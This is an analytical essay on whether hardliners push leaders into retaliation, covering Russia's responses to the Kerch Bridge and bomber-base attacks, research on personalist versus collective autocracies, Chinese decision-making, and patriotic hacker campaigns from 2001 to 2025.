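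### What the hardliners can threaten

In 2022 the hardliners included generals, security officials, television hosts such as Vladimir Solovyov, and military bloggers, who post news from the front on the messaging app Telegram and raise money for soldiers. Ramzan Kadyrov, the leader of Chechnya, and Yevgeny Prigozhin, who owned the Wagner mercenary company, were also hardliners, and both had their own troops.

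Only hardliners with troops could threaten Putin directly. In June 2023 Prigozhin sent his fighters towards Moscow to force out the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu. He gave up within a day and died in a plane crash two months later. The bloggers are much weaker. Pertsev (2025), in *Why Is the Kremlin Punishing Pro-War Russian Bloggers?*, doubts that they could start mass protests, because their real supporters are a small, passive part of society that will back Putin whatever he does.

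Bloggers can make an attack hard to hide. After Ukraine bombed Russian air bases in 2025, they reposted every video that Ukraine's security service released, according to Worldcrunch's *Why Putin still tolerates the Z critics and why it won't last*. State television could have ignored the burning aircraft, but many of the people who cared most would have seen them anyway.

The Kremlin has several reasons to put up with this. Pertsev argues that the bloggers' demands for general mobilisation make Putin look balanced to a tired public. USIP's *How Russia’s Military Bloggers Shape the Course of Putin’s War* adds that the bloggers have backers in the elite, who use them in feuds between agencies. Engelsberg Ideas' *Moscow’s war bloggers and the grammar of dissent* points out that complaints about missing equipment keep the conversation away from whether Russia should be fighting at all. Putin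 met a group of the bloggers in June 2023, listened to complaints about bureaucrats and shortages, and conceded that Russia could have prepared its border defences better.

According to Daily Sabah's *Russia’s war hawks press Putin to continue with war in Ukraine*, hawks must not criticise Putin personally or the army's top commanders. The authorities enforce the rule about commanders unevenly. Igor Girkin, a former security officer who led fighters in eastern Ukraine in 2014, broke both rules. Police arrested him in July 2023, a month after Prigozhin's mutiny, and a court later sentenced him to four years for inciting extremism. Until then, the authorities had not carried out a major crackdown on the pro-war camp during the invasion, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Putin cracks down on pro-war opposition as all-out war falters*.

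More bloggers got into trouble in 2025, but Pertsev traces those cases to private quarrels, several of them over shrinking donations, in which one side had friends in the security forces. If he is right, punishment is weak evidence of how hawkish a blogger was.

### The Kerch Bridge, October 2022

The Kerch Bridge joins Russia to Crimea, which Russia annexed in 2014. Putin opened its road section by driving a truck across. On 8 October 2022, the day after his seventieth birthday, a truck exploded on the bridge, killing several people, collapsing part of the road and setting fire to a fuel train.

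The Kremlin first tried to play down the Kerch Bridge attack. Stepanenko, Bailey and colleagues noted in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, October 8* that the Kremlin did not accuse Ukraine, which had not claimed responsibility, and that officials reportedly sent the media a guide to downplaying the damage. The government had been similarly reticent after losing the *Moskva* in April and after a strike on an airfield in Crimea.

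This time the hardliners objected. One blogger warned that people would mistake a failure to retaliate for weakness in the president. Others asked why former president Dmitry Medvedev, who had called any attack on the bridge a red line, was silent. The government therefore faced an audience cost as well as the damage from inaction. According to Stepanenko and colleagues, nationalists were criticising Putin directly for the first time. They wanted missiles fired at Ukrainian infrastructure, though none seems to have called for the use of nuclear weapons.

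On the same day, the defence ministry named General Sergei Surovikin commander of the whole war. It had never publicly named one before, and Surovikin reportedly favoured attacks on civilian infrastructure, according to Meduza's *Who is ‘General Armageddon?’* (2022). Prigozhin and the bloggers were delighted. BBC's *Ukraine war* called the appointment a sop to the hardliners.

On 10 October Russia fired more than 84 cruise missiles and 24 drones at over 20 Ukrainian cities, by the Ukrainian military's count, and killed 19 people. Putin called the strikes a response to terrorism and said it was "not possible" to leave Ukraine's attacks unanswered, as Arab News' *Putin says response to Ukrainian attacks will be ‘severe’* (2022) reported. Kadyrov, who had spent weeks criticising the defence ministry, declared himself "100% happy", and a state television presenter filmed himself dancing. The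 nationalist writer Zakhar Prilepin was one of the few who worried, and he predicted in The Moscow Times' *Just the Beginning* (2022) that Ukraine would inevitably strike Russian cities in return.

Putin gave the hardliners less than they wanted. He kept Shoigu, whom many of them wanted sacked, and said that future responses would match the threat. Stepanenko, Barros and colleagues, in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, October 10*, read that statement partly as advice not to expect daily bombardments of this kind, because Russia was running short of precision missiles.

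Surovikin's popularity soon helped the Kremlin manage a retreat as well. In November he recommended on television that Russia abandon Kherson, the only regional capital it had captured since the invasion. Kadyrov and Prigozhin praised him for it, though they had harshly criticized other generals for smaller retreats. A leader who has to disappoint hardliners may do better to have someone they admire announce the bad news.

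### Whether the strikes were already planned

Ukrainian military intelligence said that on 2 and 3 October, almost a week before the explosion, the Kremlin had ordered preparations for mass missile strikes (Hunder, *Ukraine says Russia had been preparing attacks since start of October*). It also said that seven bombers had moved to Olenya, an Arctic air base, on 8 October to load missiles (Babel, *Ukrainian military intelligence*). Kyiv had a reason to say this, because Ukrainians might otherwise have blamed the strikes on whoever blew up the bridge.

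But other evidence also suggests that Russia planned the strikes before the bridge explosion. The White House spokesman John Kirby said Russia had probably been planning them for quite some time, though the explosion might have sped them up (quoted in The Kyiv Independent's *White House*). Putin himself said the strike followed a General Staff plan, according to Interfax's *Massive strike on targets in Ukraine delivered at Russian Defense Ministry's proposal* (2022). It would also have been difficult to choose targets in 20 cities and prepare more than 80 missiles in two days. Hird, Barros and colleagues, in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, October 11*, are almost certainly right that Surovikin did not plan the whole operation on his first day in the job.

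The explosion therefore probably affected the timing of the strikes and Putin's stated reason for them more than the decision to prepare them. But on 1 October, a week before the explosion, Russian troops had abandoned the town of Lyman, and Kadyrov had publicly attacked the defence ministry and suggested using low-yield nuclear weapons. If the orders to prepare the strikes went out over the next two days, the hardliners may have helped cause them. The defeat at Lyman would explain the orders equally well, since generals who were losing on the ground had reason to look for another way to hurt Ukraine.

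Russia's targets offer some evidence of its motive. The strikes damaged 29 critical infrastructure sites, but missiles also hit a playground, a park and dozens of residential buildings. Stepanenko and colleagues thought the strikes wasted scarce weapons that Russia needed at the front. That suggests a political motive for the first day's strikes. But Russia kept bombing the power grid all winter, long after the bridge had left the news, which looks more like a military campaign than revenge.

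The next attack on the bridge had a similar result. On 17 July 2023 Ukrainian sea drones damaged it and killed a couple travelling by car. The following night Russia bombed Odesa and called the attack a "mass revenge strike". Russia had also just pulled out of a deal that let Ukraine export grain by sea, so it had another reason to attack Ukraine's ports. On 3 June 2025 Ukraine set off explosives under the bridge's supports. Traffic resumed within hours and the Kremlin said there was no damage. By then the hardliners had a more serious complaint, Ukraine's attack on Russian bombers two days earlier.

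### The bomber bases, June 2025

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine launched 117 small drones from containers it had smuggled deep into Russia and attacked bombers on their runways, one group of them in Siberia. The estimates of the damage differ widely:

| Source of the estimate | Aircraft hit | Aircraft destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 41 | About half |
| American officials | Up to 20 | About 10 |
| A NATO official | At least 40 | 10 to 13 |
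| Russia's defence ministry | "Several" caught fire | Not stated |

The American figures come from Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025) and the NATO figures from Novaya Gazeta Europe's *NATO says Ukrainian drone operation destroyed 10 to 13 Russian planes* (2025). Satellite photographs support a total of roughly ten wrecks. Euromaidan Press' *Satellite images reveal wreckage of Russian strategic bombers* reports that an early analysis of two radar images found four bombers destroyed and up to three more destroyed or heavily damaged.

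Nobody was reported killed, but the bombers were part of Russia's nuclear forces, and its factories no longer make most of the types that burned. Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in 2024, lists attacks that disrupt its nuclear forces among the possible grounds for using nuclear weapons. Hardliners could therefore claim that Putin's own policy justified the response they wanted. Some called for nuclear strikes and mass mobilisation, according to Fakti's *In Russia, they want Putin to escalate the war* (2025). The blogger Roman Alyokhin hoped for a response at least as tough as America's after Pearl Harbor. Many hardliners had already wanted escalation. Two weeks before the attack, Reuters' *Russian nationalists press Putin to fight on in Ukraine* (2025) described their campaign against a peace settlement.

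Putin did not rush to respond. His negotiators met the Ukrainians in Istanbul the next day and agreed to exchange prisoners. On 4 June he denounced Ukraine on television for sabotaging a railway bridge, an attack that had killed seven people, but did not mention the bombers. He discussed them by telephone with President Trump that day. Trump announced afterwards that Putin had said "very strongly, that he will have to respond", as quoted in The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine struck fewer Russian bombers during Operation Spiderweb than estimated*.

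On the night of 5–6 June Russia fired 407 drones and 45 missiles at Ukraine, killing three rescue workers and injuring 49 people by the first count, according to The Insider's *Russia unleashes large-scale air attack on Ukraine days after Operation Spiderweb* (2025). The defence ministry described it as a response to Ukrainian terrorism. It was a large attack, but Russia had carried out comparable ones before losing any bombers:

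| Night | Drones | Missiles | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24–25 May | 298 | 69 | A week before the bomber attack |
| 31 May–1 June | 472 | 7 | Hours before it |
| 5–6 June | 407 | 45 | Described as retaliation |

DW (2025) reported that Russia fired a record 472 drones just before the bomber attack. Russia's "retaliation" used fewer drones than this earlier attack and fewer missiles than the attack of 24–25 May.

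The monthly totals are more ambiguous. Russia launched 5,337 drones in June, 27% above the previous record of 4,198 in March, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Smashing previous monthly record, Russia launches 5,337 kamikaze drones against Ukraine* (2025). In July it launched 6,297. But RNZ's *Russian drone strikes on Ukraine hits all-time record in July* (2025) called July the third monthly increase in a row, so the rise began in May. Combined monthly totals of drones and missiles had already almost doubled between December and May, according to Radio Free Europe's *Amid Stalled Talks, Russia Has Massively Increased Air Attacks On Ukraine* (2025). An analyst quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Russia launches record 6,297 drones at Ukraine in July 2025* (2025) attributes the growth to new drone factories. The totals also exaggerate the growth in firepower, because about half of July's drones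 were decoys without explosives, according to Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. VII* (2025).

It is hard to see any effect of the bomber attack in the strike figures, except possibly in the number of missiles. Russia fired more missiles in June than in any earlier month of 2025, and some of them may have been a reprisal. The bombardment was growing anyway, and Putin seems to have described one night of it as retaliation.

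### What other Russians wanted

The hardliners did not speak for most Russians. In October 2022, after the missile strikes, the independent Levada Center found that 57% favoured peace talks and 36% favoured continuing the fighting. A month earlier the two groups had been almost equal. By August 2025 the figures were 66% and 27%. Some Russians will not tell a pollster what they think, and most of those who wanted talks did not want to give back occupied land, but the polls do not suggest that the public was demanding escalation.

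Putin's mobilisation of reservists in September 2022 probably explains much of the first shift, because it made the war a personal danger to millions of families. It also helps explain why he has been so unwilling to order another mobilisation, however often the hardliners ask. Missile strikes please the hardliners without requiring him to call up more reservists.

### Louder demands and fewer drones

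In late December 2025 Russia accused Ukraine of sending 91 drones to attack one of Putin's residences. Ukraine denied it, and American intelligence reportedly found that Ukraine had not targeted him. On 9 January 2026 Russia announced that it had fired an Oreshnik, a new ballistic missile, at western Ukraine in retaliation. If the attack never happened, anger about it can't explain why Russia fired the missile.

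The demands grew louder in June 2026, when Ukrainian drones hit Moscow, St Petersburg and Crimea. After a drone set fire to a Moscow oil refinery, the nationalist tycoon Konstantin Malofeyev asked why Russia was not using its nuclear weapons. Andrew Osborn of Reuters reported that others wanted Putin to abandon talks with Washington or kill Ukraine's president. Sources close to the Kremlin told him that Putin could tolerate such talk, and Putin took none of these steps.

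The Konrad Adenauer Foundation counted 5,920 long-range drones and missiles fired by Russia in June, almost a quarter fewer than the 7,717 in May. The Ukrainian air force suspected that Russia was sending more drones to the front line instead, so the drop was not necessarily restraint. But the bombing of Ukrainian cities should have increased if the hardliners had controlled it.

Hardliners may have had more effect on the choice of targets. Conflict Intelligence Team's *Dispatch, Jun 22-26, 2026* (2026) describes stepped-up attacks on Ukrainian substations, apparently in return for strikes on Crimea, and on filling stations in return for strikes on refineries. Hitting a similar kind of target is easy to explain to an angry audience, as was Iran's decision to match the number of American bombs. Attacking filling stations also has a military use, since Ukraine's army needs fuel.

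The heavier strikes on Kyiv that spring may have been meant for a different audience, the Russian public. Associated Press' *With a stalemate in Ukraine and discontent at home* (2026) suggested in May that Putin hoped escalation would lift his approval and persuade pessimistic Russians that their country could still win. If so, it did not work for long. A Kremlin-linked pollster recorded a fall in his approval in mid-June, according to ISW's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, June 30, 2026* (2026), and more Russians were searching online for when the war would end. *Doves and hawks vie for Putin's attention to end the Ukraine war* (Aris, 2026) describes an elite that was also divided by then, between people who wanted to freeze the war and people who wanted a general mobilisation to win it.

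### Pressure, cover or strategy

The case that hardliners pushed Putin into retaliating is strongest for October 2022. The Kremlin at first played down the Kerch Bridge explosion, and bloggers turned on Putin himself. Two days after the explosion, he ordered the kind of strike they had been demanding. Even then, he probably used a plan the army had already prepared.

In June 2025 Putin looks more like a leader using the hardliners' anger as cover. By telling Trump that he would "have to" respond, he presented the next bombardment as something Ukraine had forced on him. Trump more or less accepted this, and said after the strike that Ukraine had given Putin a reason to bomb it. The Oreshnik launch is better evidence that Putin used anger as cover, because the Russian government itself seems to have supplied the grievance.

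Military reasons best explain how much Russia fired. The totals followed factory output and the needs of the front more closely than the mood on Telegram. The hardliners' influence shows mainly in when Russia struck, what it hit and how it described its strikes.

The expected cost of retaliation, *K*, explains which of the hardliners' demands Putin met. Russia was already bombing Ukraine, so one more night of missiles added little to *K*. Nuclear use or mobilisation would have added a great deal, and he refused both. A government at peace has no ongoing bombardment to present as revenge, so it can satisfy hardliners who demand a strike only by starting one.

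## One-man rule, collective leadership and room for restraint

Putin refused the hardliners' most dangerous demands and stayed in power. He runs a *personalist regime*, in which few people can punish the ruler. Under *collective leadership*, senior figures can remove or restrain the leader. The best-known research on autocracies finds that personalist rulers are the most likely to start conflicts, even though they should find it easier to leave an attack unanswered because they have less to fear from people who think them weak.

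### Weeks's four kinds of autocracy

Jessica Weeks argues that senior officials who want to remove their leader have to act together, because anyone who moves alone will probably end up in prison. If the leader runs the secret police, he is likely to hear of the plot before it is ready. If he also controls appointments, officials may put up with a bad leader because they expect to lose their posts when he does. Nikita Khrushchev lacked both protections. The KGB did not answer to him alone, and in October 1964 it helped the plotters remove him instead of warning him. Nearly all the other top officials kept their posts after his removal.

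In 2008 Weeks used this argument to challenge the idea that only democracies make credible threats. She studied disputes between 1946 and 1999 in which one state threatened or used force, and measured how often the target replied with military action. After controlling for differences in power, distance and the issue at stake, targets replied about 27% of the time when the challenger was a democracy or a single-party state, 37% when it was a military regime and 48% when it was personalist. This fits Fearon's theory, because a threat is easier to dismiss if nobody can punish the leader for dropping it.

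Weeks then turned from threats to who starts disputes, in the paper *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) and the book *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014). She sorted autocracies by whether anyone could remove the leader and whether the powerful figures in the regime were civilians or soldiers. She built her measure of personalism on yes-or-no questions that the political scientist Barbara Geddes had answered for each regime, such as whether the leader personally controls the security services and whether high office depends on his favour.

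| Type | Who can remove the leader | Example | Country-years, 1945–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Civilian officials | China after Mao | 627 |
| Junta | Military officers | Argentina, 1976–83 | 294 |
| Boss | Almost nobody (the leader is a civilian) | Iraq under Saddam Hussein | 548 |
| Strongman | Almost nobody (the leader is a soldier) | Egypt under Nasser | 584 |

Bosses and strongmen were significantly more likely than machines to start military disputes, and machines were no more likely to do so than democracies. Juntas also started more disputes than machines. Bosses and strongmen lost more of the wars they entered, yet were far more likely to keep power after a defeat. Weeks concludes that they risk war because they can survive losing. She also thinks officers are quicker than civilians to give up on diplomacy, and that the armed services can gain from a war.

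Reiter, Downes and colleagues (2016) reviewed Weeks's book in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7*, and found it broadly convincing, with some gaps. Alex Weisiger calculated that her four regime types cover only about 41% of the country-years outside stable democracy. The rest are in new or unstable regimes and in cases such as Iran and the Gulf monarchies. More than 60% of the country-years under machines were communist, so Marxist patience could explain their caution just as well as restraint by civilian colleagues. Weisiger's rough check suggested that the result came mainly from non-communist machines, such as Mexico and Malaysia. That supports Weeks's theory but makes it a less reliable guide to China.

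### Starting a fight and answering an attack

All of this concerns leaders who chose to start a conflict. A leader who has just been attacked did not choose the timing, and his colleagues may blame him for doing too little as well as too much. A leader whom nobody can punish for recklessness can also show restraint without being punished for it.

Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 is one of Weeks's main examples of a boss taking a wild gamble, but nine years earlier he had not retaliated for Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor. Assad, who also had few colleagues to fear, did not retaliate for the attack on Al Kibar. Both men faced a much stronger enemy, so these cases show only that one-man rule is compatible with restraint.

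Weeks's 2008 data record whether the target of a threat or attack retaliated, but she sorted the responses by the challenger's type of government. Sorting them by the target's type would come closer to measuring which governments can safely choose not to retaliate. The result would still be biased, because attackers prefer targets they expect not to retaliate.

In the model of the leader's choice, a secure ruler has a low cost of inaction, but bad advice can cancel the whole benefit of that security. Suppose *C* is 0.5 instead of 4, with everything else unchanged. After a fully public attack, the cost to him is 0.5 for doing nothing, about 0.6 for staging and 3 for full retaliation, so he does best to ignore the attack. If his generals tell him that *K*, the expected cost of retaliating, is 2 when it is really 5, full retaliation appears to have no cost, and he orders it.

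A secure ruler can also hold his forces to a limited strike. That may have been impossible in Iran after the supreme leader died in February 2026.

But such a ruler may be less secure than he looks. If he has presented himself as the nation's sole protector, he has no committee to share the blame when the country is attacked. He may not care about his approval rating, but he has to care whether his bodyguards and generals still think he is strong. Losing power can be dangerous. Hein Goemans, another of the reviewers, counted 121 South American leaders who lost office between 1945 and 1982. About 38% of them left irregularly, mostly through coups or similar means, and three quarters of those went into exile, went to prison or died.

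Goemans argues, contrary to Weeks, that an audience able to remove a leader may push him into a war he would otherwise have avoided. If a leader already expects his colleagues to overthrow him, a lost war adds little to his punishment, while a victory might save him. Goemans thinks this happened in Argentina in 1982, when General Galtieri invaded the Falkland Islands partly because he feared the navy's commander, Admiral Anaya. Weeks agrees that Anaya mattered, but replies that the junta's members had wanted the islands before they took power, and that Galtieri later went to prison for invading.

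Alexander Downes points to Japan in the 1930s, where a civilian prime minister could lose his job for opposing force. The army or navy could bring down any cabinet by withdrawing its minister. In 1931 the army in Manchuria provoked a war against the prime minister's orders, and the following year junior naval officers murdered his successor. Weeks answers that she counts Japan as a junta by 1937 because officers had become the audience that mattered. That is a fair defence, but it means an outsider must know who could remove a leader before predicting whether a committee will restrain him, and this may be the hardest thing to find out in a crisis.

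### Khrushchev and the U-2

American spy planes had been crossing the Soviet Union since 1956. Khrushchev mostly kept quiet about them, because complaining publicly would have meant admitting he could not stop them. On 1 May 1960 his air defences finally shot one down.

Khrushchev led a machine, by Weeks's classification. He had staked a great deal on better relations with the United States. He had toured the country the previous autumn, President Eisenhower was due to visit the Soviet Union in June, and a summit was about to open in Paris. In January Khrushchev had also announced that he would cut the armed forces by 1.2 million men, which many officers resented. The American spy plane's flight over the Urals strengthened the case of those who doubted his policy.

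Khrushchev tried both to embarrass Washington and to save the summit. After revealing that he had the pilot, he suggested that Eisenhower might not have known about the flight. If Eisenhower had agreed, Khrushchev could have blamed American militarists and kept Eisenhower as a partner. But Eisenhower accepted responsibility on 11 May, partly because denying knowledge of the flight would have meant admitting that he did not control his own intelligence service.

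In Paris Khrushchev demanded that Eisenhower condemn the flights and punish the people responsible. Eisenhower said only that the flights had stopped and would not resume. Khrushchev walked out and cancelled the June visit. His defence minister, Marshal Malinovsky, had stayed at his side throughout, which some Western observers took as a sign that the army was watching him.

He did not retaliate with force. On his way home he stopped in East Berlin, where many people expected him to move against the Western garrisons, and said that the Berlin question could wait for another summit. His colleagues' displeasure, or his fear of it, seems to have led him to abandon the negotiation, but not to go to war. That is a discouraging precedent for MAIM, which depends on the victim bargaining as well as holding back.

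The U-2 shoot-down weakened Khrushchev, but it's hard to say by how much. In 1969 he told a visiting American doctor that he had never been in full control again after it. Sceptics in the leadership and the army did gain ground in the years that followed, but Khrushchev was retired when he said this and was explaining his own failure. Anastas Mikoyan, a colleague who favoured better relations, blamed Khrushchev's temper for wrecking the summit. When his colleagues removed him in 1964, they complained mainly about farming, endless reorganisations, his bullying, and foreign gambles such as Cuba.

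### What a ruler gets to hear

In *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), Tyler Jost argues that the arrangements that inform a leader best also give officials the means to punish him, so many leaders choose worse information for their own safety. Mastro (2025), in *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, describes the main types of arrangement. In an integrated system, diplomats, soldiers and spies discuss a problem together and can correct one another. In a siloed system, each agency reports to the leader separately, so nobody catches its mistakes. In a fragmented system, the leader shuts the agencies out, and they stop collecting information that he won't use.

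Jost classified the institutions of 152 countries from 1946 to 2015. Leaders with integrated institutions were more likely to achieve their aims in international crises. In Mastro's reading, a country's institutions were a better predictor of the quality of its decisions than whether it was a democracy.

Mao Zedong dominated Chinese politics throughout his career. In the ChinaTalk interview *CCP Wartime Decisionmaking*, Jost describes how Mao learned in the spring of 1962 that Chiang Kai-shek, the ruler of Taiwan, was planning to invade. Diplomats and generals still debated the threat fairly openly. The Foreign Ministry guessed that the Americans were not behind the plan and asked them through their ambassador in Warsaw. President Kennedy personally approved the reassuring answer. Mao mobilised troops in public view but did not attack.

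By 1969 the Cultural Revolution had wrecked the ministries. Mao feared a Soviet attack and decided to strike first as a warning, so in March Chinese troops ambushed Soviet forces on the border. Soviet records contain no sign of a planned attack before then. The ambush helped create the danger Mao was trying to prevent. Soviet forces hit back, opened a second front in August and hinted at using nuclear weapons.

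Jost explains that officials cut off from a leader try to guess what he believes. They look for evidence that supports his views, or write reports too vague to be proved wrong. This is plausible, though Mao had another reason for caution in 1962, when China was still suffering from the famine caused by his Great Leap Forward.

Mastro objects that officials often don't know the truth either, and that leaders can ignore good intelligence. It is also unclear which system is fast enough in a crisis. In the first hours after an attack, a leader needs to know who did it, how many people died and whether more attacks are coming. A committee that compares every agency's report may give him the best answer, but too late for his first public statement.

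Elected leaders can have the same problem. Mastro describes how President Johnson made decisions about Vietnam at informal Tuesday lunches, and thinks President Trump's weakening of the bureaucracy fits Jost's account of a fragmented system.

### Putin, Jiang and Xi

Putin's record illustrates the difference between starting a war and answering an attack. Three days before he invaded Ukraine in 2022, he held a televised meeting at which his senior officials endorsed, one by one, his policy towards its eastern regions. When his foreign intelligence chief, Sergei Naryshkin, stammered and gave the wrong answer, Putin corrected him condescendingly. It is hard to imagine anyone in that room warning him that the invasion might fail. Yet when Ukraine hit the Kerch Bridge and the bomber bases, he avoided the most dangerous responses. Perhaps he had learned from months of war about harmful consequences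 that his advisers would not mention.

A group with the power to remove its leader may still give him poor information. Jiang Zemin's colleagues could restrain him, and he settled with Washington in 1999 and 2001, but his committee did not give him reliable information. According to Mastro, Jost found that China's agencies still did little to check one another's claims in 2001, which made the leaders overconfident about how the Americans would respond. This fits the accounts of how the army's version of the collision reached the top.

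Xi Jinping is harder to classify. Weeks generally treated China after 1976 as a machine, and in the 2016 roundtable Dan Reiter took this to mean China was unlikely to start dangerous disputes. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) likewise placed China among autocracies with legal rules for removing the leader and estimated that their audience costs were roughly as high as those of democracies facing a rival.

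In March of that year, however, China's legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency by 2,958 votes to 2. Xi took a third term as Party leader in October 2022 and filled the Politburo Standing Committee with allies. In October 2025 the Party expelled General He Weidong, one of its two top generals, and in January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation into the other, Zhang Youxia. Judged by Geddes's questions about appointments and the security services, China today would be much closer to a boss regime.

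So far Xi has behaved like a ruler secure enough to show restraint. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan despite Beijing's warnings. Aksoy, Enamorado and Yang (2024) note in *Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War* that many Chinese people were angry at what they saw as an inadequate military response, and argue that this put pressure on the leadership. Xi waited until she had left, then ordered large exercises and missile launches into the sea around the island. He secured his third term two months later, so the anger evidently did him little harm. He also avoided force after Galwan and after the Americans shot down the balloon.

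None of these was a deadly public attack by a great power. Jiang faced one in 1999 and also held back, so we can't tell from the two men's records whether a committee or a single ruler is better at restraint. China was also much weaker then, which gave Jiang a stronger reason to avoid a fight than Xi would have.

The purges of Xi's generals could mean that he is secure enough to dismiss anyone, or that he is afraid of them. Either way, their successors have reason to be careful about what they tell him. Mastro suggests inferring Xi's fears from China's institutions. By Jost's reasoning, a leader worried mainly about foreign threats keeps several agencies reporting to him, even if he keeps them separate from each other, while one worried mainly about domestic threats excludes them.

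Outsiders would need to know who takes part in the decision and what they dare to say. Weeks's data end around 2000 and Jost's in 2015. Jost could reconstruct Mao's decisions because the Party published a chronicle of his private meetings nearly four decades after his death, but nobody has a comparable record for Xi.

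## Patriotic hackers who retaliate without orders

Xi has less control over private citizens with computers than over his navy, which will almost certainly obey an order to stay in port. *Patriotic hackers* attack a foreign country's computer systems out of national feeling and without state orders. They mostly use two simple methods: defacement, which replaces a website's front page with a slogan, and denial-of-service attacks, which send a site so much traffic that ordinary visitors can't reach it.

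The hackers, not the leader, choose when to strike, whom to hit and how hard. Open cyberattacks are a step on MAIM's escalation ladder, so if hackers strike after their government has decided to absorb an act of sabotage, its rival could think the government is escalating.

### Volunteers and impostors

Independent volunteers act on their own, and their government at most tolerates them. Encouraged volunteers respond when their government calls for recruits or suggests targets. State units also pose as volunteers so their government can deny responsibility. The cases below mainly concern real volunteers, but foreigners often can't tell them from impostors.

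Many people long believed that Handala, a pro-Iranian group, was independent, but by March 2026 security researchers considered it a front for Iran's intelligence ministry, according to Space War. Serious physical damage is itself a reason to suspect that a state is involved. *From Protest to Power Plant* (2025) describes how Predatory Sparrow, supposedly a group of pro-Israel activists, attacked the machinery of three Iranian steel manufacturers in June 2022. Press reports widely link the group to Israel.

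Experts disagree about how often patriotic hackers act on their own. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security judged in January 2026 that non-state hackers almost certainly planned most of their attacks on Canadian industrial equipment independently, and advised against reading such attacks as state policy. *Beyond Hacktivism*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that pro-Iranian groups' shared targets, timing and attack scripts suggest central direction. Both could be right, since the Canadian examples involve pro-Russian and pro-Hamas hackers rather than pro-Iranian ones.

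### The exchange of April and May 2001

After the collision near Hainan, hackers on both sides attacked websites. The security company iDefense estimated that by 2 May Chinese hackers had defaced some 300 American websites and pro-American hackers had compromised at least 395 Chinese ones, according to eWeek's *Analysts Downplay U.S.-China E-War*. iDefense counted only sites with overtly political messages. Another company, TruSecure, reported far more.

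PoizonBox, a group that became prominent on the American side, had defaced a Chinese site two days before the collision, so the collision did not start all of the hacking. The BBC reported that the Honker Union, a loose network of Chinese hackers, then announced an "electronic graffiti blitz" of its own.

The largest wave of attacks came after the two governments had settled the most dangerous part of their dispute. The American crew flew home on 12 April, but Chinese hackers planned their main campaign for 30 April to 7 May. That week included May Day, Youth Day and the anniversary of the Belgrade bombing, according to a warning republished by LinuxSecurity.

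The hacking did little damage. Out-Law reported that Chinese hackers posted an accusation on the US Energy Department's website and claimed to have overloaded the House of Representatives' email servers. StrategyPage's *China* (2001) reported that some American sites lost data, but that more serious attacks on government sites failed. Neither government seems to have escalated because of the hacking.

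It was unclear how far Beijing was responsible. *Chinese Hack U.S. Websites* (Hearn, 2001) described a campaign that ordinary citizens organised and the authorities tolerated. A year later, LinuxSecurity (2002) still attributed the defacement of more than 50 US Army web pages to "supporters or agents" of China, leaving open whether the hackers were working for the state.

Chinese state media later condemned the attacks as illegal, and the hackers did not repeat them on the same scale at the first anniversary. But according to EBSCO, China informally encouraged hackers as late as 2004, and only then organised its operations around long-term goals. Officials may have objected more to hackers deciding when to attack than to the hacking itself.

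### Estonia, 2007

In April 2007 Estonia's government moved a Soviet war memorial from the centre of Tallinn to a military cemetery. Many Russians took this as an insult to their war dead. One man died in riots in Tallinn, and denial-of-service attacks disrupted Estonian ministries, newspapers and banks for about three weeks. The largest bank had to suspend its online service for an hour or two at a time.

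Some attackers were individuals following instructions on Russian-language forums, while others used networks of hijacked computers. Estonia's foreign minister accused the Kremlin, but the defence minister later admitted he had no proof. Russia refused to help the investigation, and Estonia convicted one person, a local student, who paid a fine of about $1,600. Two years after the attacks, an activist in a pro-Kremlin youth movement said he had taken part.

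Journalists called the attacks on Estonia the first cyberwar, which was an exaggeration. Estonian officials discussed whether such attacks could trigger NATO's promise of collective defence, but never invoked it. The government treated the attacks as a security problem and improved its defences.

### The IT Army of Ukraine

Ukraine's government openly recruited volunteers. On 26 February 2022, two days after Russia's full-scale invasion, the digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, invited people to join what became the IT Army of Ukraine. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes its two parts. One distributes targets and ready-made tools on Telegram, where it gained about 300,000 subscribers within weeks. The other is an in-house team with likely links to Ukraine's defence and intelligence services. The volunteers have targeted banks, online pharmacies, food delivery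 companies and the Moscow Stock Exchange.

The group was much weaker than its subscriber count suggested. In *Getting Bored of Cyberwar*, Vu, Thomas and colleagues (2022) collected reports of some 358,000 defacements worldwide and records of 1.7 million denial-of-service attacks, from two months before the invasion to four months after it. Defacements of Russian sites jumped to 209 on the day of the invasion, but one person carried out 178 of them. That surge faded after about two weeks, and the surge in denial-of-service attacks faded after about a month. Fewer than 7% of the defacements of Russian and Ukrainian sites carried a message supporting either side, and nearly half were done for amusement or reputation.

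Vu and colleagues did not study skilled hackers who keep their work private. A committed core also stayed on after the crowd lost interest, and by 2025 the top contributors were running nearly 350 machines each, according to Small Wars Journal (2025). The IT Army says it has helped Ukrainian drone strikes by disabling security cameras, according to Kyiv Post. That would be a real military contribution, but many of the group's claims are hard to verify, according to The Record's *How Ukraine’s volunteer hackers have created a ‘coordinated machine’ around low-level attacks*.

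Russia was already bombing Ukrainian cities, so it had little room to escalate over a bank's website. The greater danger may be to third countries. CyberScoop's *Research questions potentially dangerous implications of Ukraine’s IT Army* describes Swiss-based researcher Stefan Soesanto's warning that volunteers could drag other states or private companies into the conflict. Vu and colleagues mention that hundreds of users on a Czech university's network attacked Russian sites in the week after the invasion.

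### India and Pakistan, May 2025

In April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan and fired missiles at it on 7 May, and the two countries fought until a ceasefire on 10 May. Hackers on both sides joined in, with help from sympathisers as far away as Indonesia and Morocco. Police in the Indian state of Maharashtra counted about 1.5 million attempted attacks on Indian sites, of which only 150 succeeded.

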